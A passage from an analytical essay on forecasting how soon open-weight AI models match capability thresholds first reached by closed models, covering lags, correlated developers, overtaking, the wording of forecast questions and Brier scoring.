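A new method can also suddenly widen the leader's lead. Forecasters disagree about whether this happened with Mythos Preview. *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* concludes that it did, and suggests that the model may belong to a new, larger class, in which case the jump could be temporary. *How good is Mythos?* puts the model one to two months ahead of trend in general ability and less than one month ahead in hacking.

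Part of the disagreement comes from the choice of models. Anthropic's chart shows only its own models and implies a lead of five to seven months over the earlier trend. Most of that lead disappears when the comparison uses the best models from all companies. A lag starts with the first closed model from any company, so the comparison with all companies is the right one here.

Even a real jump by the leader need not delay open-weight models. If the leader reaches some level six months earlier than expected and the followers reach it when they would have anyway, the lag is six months longer but the open-weight date hasn't moved. A forecaster who sees a closed model reach the level early and adds the usual lag will then expect open-weight models to reach it too soon. But followers can also learn what to try from the leader's success, as DeepSeek did from o1, and then the usual lag applies from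 the new date. Open-weight models matched most of the April 2026 jump in hacking ability within five months, which favours using the usual lag.

A simple way to include the risk is to mix two cases. With an 85% chance of the normal lag and a 15% chance of a doubled one, the example gives

0.85 × 39% + 0.15 × 14% ≈ 35%

### Developers that succeed or fail together

Combining separate estimates for each Chinese company requires an assumption about whether their results are independent. If five companies each had a 30% chance of crossing a threshold within a year, and their results were independent, the chance that at least one did so would be 1 − 0.7⁵, or 83%.

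But the companies use the same published methods, depend on the same supply of chips, learn from the same American models and answer to the same government. Suppose instead that there are two equally likely scenarios. In one, chips and access are plentiful and each company has a 55% chance. In the other, both are scarce and each has a 5% chance. Each company's average chance is still 30%, but the chance of at least one crossing falls to 60%.

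The formula avoids most of this problem by using the lag of the first open-weight model from any company. That lag already reflects how many companies are trying and how much they have in common. The two routes may still fail for the same reason, since a Chinese ban on open releases would block both. In the example, if the whole 10% chance of no release came from such a ban, the answer would fall only from 39.2% to 39.0%.

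Internal models are harder to account for. Raschka notes that companies may have reached his scores earlier with private models, and outsiders can't correct for that. The formula above should therefore start from the first public closed model. Whether some company already has the capability internally needs a separate forecast, with an earlier date and a wider margin of error.

### If a follower gets there first

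A lag can't represent a follower that overtakes the leader. The separate route, s, covers this case and any other open-weight crossing without an earlier closed one. Theft also belongs under s, because it is a way around the lag. State of AI Report predicts that an AI-led attack will steal the complete weights of a closed frontier model by the time of its 2027 edition. If the thieves then published the weights, the lag would be the time the theft took.

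Whether a Chinese or open-weight model has ever led depends on the ranking. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* says that American and Chinese models have traded the lead several times since early 2025. FutureSearch, a company that produces forecasts with AI, wrote in mid-2026 that no open-weight model had ever held first place outright on a broad composite index. It gives a 35 to 45% chance that one will do so in 2027, and a 13% chance that one will lead on at least a quarter of the days that year.

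These figures allow a rough check on the 5%. Suppose an open-weight model has a 13% chance of leading for 40% of the year and a 27% chance of leading for 10% of it. Open-weight models would then lead on about 8% of days on average. If a threshold crossing is equally likely on any day, and has an 80% chance of happening at all, an open-weight model has about a 6% chance of making it first. The lengths of those leads are guesses, and a model can lead a general index without leading in a dangerous skill, but 5% is at least the right order of magnitude.

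A trend line gives a much higher figure. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) estimates that the length of task a model can complete doubles every 3.9 months for open models and every 5.5 months for closed ones. Closed models are ahead by a factor of 1.74. If both rates continued, open models would draw level after

log₂(1.74) / (1/3.9 − 1/5.5) ≈ 11 months

or around the summer of 2027. Mozilla itself writes that the gap resets with every release cycle, and the Stanford report found that the lead of the top closed model had grown from 0.5% in August 2024 to 3.3% in March 2026. Neither is a good reason to raise s to 50%, but someone forecasting for 2028 should probably use more than 5%.

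OpenAI doesn't rule out a surprise either. According to The Star's *OpenAI expects another ‘seismic shock’ from China*, the company wrote in January 2026 that the race had become "complex and challenging to forecast". If the lag does shrink to a few weeks, the formula stops being useful, because there is no stable leader to measure from. The forecaster then has to estimate a date for each developer, open or closed, and take the earliest.

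### How published forecasts treat open models

Some well-known scenarios leave out open models. *It Is Untenable That Near-Future AI Scenario Models Like “AI 2027” Don’t Include Open Source AI* criticizes them for portraying nearly all the important effects of AI as coming from closed models controlled by one or two companies and governments. R1 and its successors support this criticism. But the post also relied on Meta's ideological commitment to open release, and Meta has since kept its strongest models closed. A forecast is safer if it doesn't depend on any one company remaining committed to open release.

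Several forecasts from 2026 directly address how Mythos Preview's abilities will spread. An anonymous project, *How long until Mythos-level capability is generally available?*, estimates when downloadable models will match Mythos Preview in reasoning, software engineering and cybersecurity. Traders on Manifold's *When will a Claude Mythos Preview-level coding model be available* forecast when the public would get a comparable coding model, open or closed.

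| Forecast | Event | Estimate | Weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| *How long until Mythos-level capability is generally available?* | downloadable models match Mythos Preview in all three areas | 85% before the end of 2026 | extends a shrinking lag; no separate chance of release |
| Manifold | public model matches it on three of five coding tests | 63% before November 2026 | doesn't separate open from closed |
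| Booz Allen, in CBINEWS | most of the 17 other models tested reach Mythos's level in cyberattack | within six months of the September report | no probability; unclear whether successors count |
| FutureSearch | open-weight model leads a broad index for a quarter of 2027 | 13% | general ability only |

The 85% forecast looks bold because it relies on the lag having fallen from 440 days to 106, and a trend in lags is a poor basis for a forecast. Kimi K3.1 Pro's results suggest it may still prove right. Sentinel's forecasters reached a similar date in April, with a much wider range.

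None of these forecasts separates the closed date, the lag, the chance of release and the chance of overtaking. So if a forecast fails, readers won't know which of its assumptions was wrong.

### Wording a question without nationality

Forecasting questions about China tend to depend on what counts as Chinese. *Will a Chinese company have the best AI model by December 31* lists eleven companies and adds a clause about headquarters, ownership and the "Chinese technology ecosystem". Someone would still have to decide whether a company in Singapore that retrained a Kimi model counts as Chinese. That decision doesn't matter for a forecast of harm, because an attacker can download the model either way.

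Manifold's question is better in this respect, since a model from any country can resolve it, but its tests are worse. One requires a score of 93.9% on SWE-bench Verified. *How good is Mythos?* explains that OpenAI audited 138 of that benchmark's 500 problems and found serious faults in 82 of them (59.4%). A model that solved every sound problem and none of those 82 would score at most 83.6%, so a higher score suggests luck or memorised answers. The question needs only three of its five conditions, so a model could still resolve it without meeting this one.

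Another common fault is to ask for a single date for several events. Metaculus (2023) asked when the first weakly general AI system would be "devised, tested, and publicly announced". The answer depends only on the announcement, so a late date could mean either that the system reached the capability threshold late or that it was announced late.

A question that avoids these problems might read: "When will anyone first publish the weights of a model that takes full control of the target in at least 20 of the 41 ExploitBench tasks?" Twenty was the average for the leading American models in July 2026. It would need some rules:

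- The weights count if anyone can download them without individual approval. The developer's country is irrelevant, and leaked weights and modified versions count too.
- An organisation other than the developer has to run the test. It may use any software and train the model further, up to a stated budget.
- The answer is the day on which the weights became public, even if the test came months later.
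- The question stays open for six months after the last date it covers, so that late tests can still decide it.
- If nobody tests the strongest open-weight models, the question is void. It does not resolve to "no".

The testers should also add flaws disclosed after the model was trained, since its training data may include answers to the original 41. A modified model counts from the day someone publishes the modified version. The developer's location doesn't affect the answer to this question, but anyone interested in China's role can ask a second one about whether the developer of the first such model has its headquarters there.

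### Scoring the answers

According to RAND Forecasting Initiative's *Forecasted Questions*, the site's consensus in October 2024 gave a 24% chance that a Chinese organisation's model would rank in the top three on Chatbot Arena within a year. One forecaster gave 4%. The Brier score is the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, with 1 for yes and 0 for no, so lower is better. If the answer was yes, the consensus scores 0.58 and that forecaster 0.92. If it was no, they score 0.06 and 0.002. By giving 4% instead of 24%, the forecaster could improve their score by about 0.06 or worsen it by 0.34.

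Under the same rule, leaving out a step of the formula worsens the expected score. Suppose the true chance of an open-weight crossing is 39%. Someone who forecasts 39% can expect a score of 0.24. Someone who ignores the lag and uses the 80% chance of a closed crossing for open weights too can expect 0.41, and someone who assumes that open-weight models never count can expect 0.39. The two mistakes worsen the score by about the same amount.

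Judges should set rules in advance for scoring near misses. The State of AI Report's record rises from 48% to 57% if partial hits earn half a point. FutureSearch's question has such a rule, which counts each day tied for first place as half a day.

It also helps to score each part of the forecast separately. For each of a dozen thresholds, a forecaster can record a date for the first closed model to cross it, a lag, a chance of release and a chance of overtaking. One crossing gives little evidence of how accurate any of these estimates are. After a dozen, a forecaster who dates the closed models well but always overestimates the lag can see this and shorten it.
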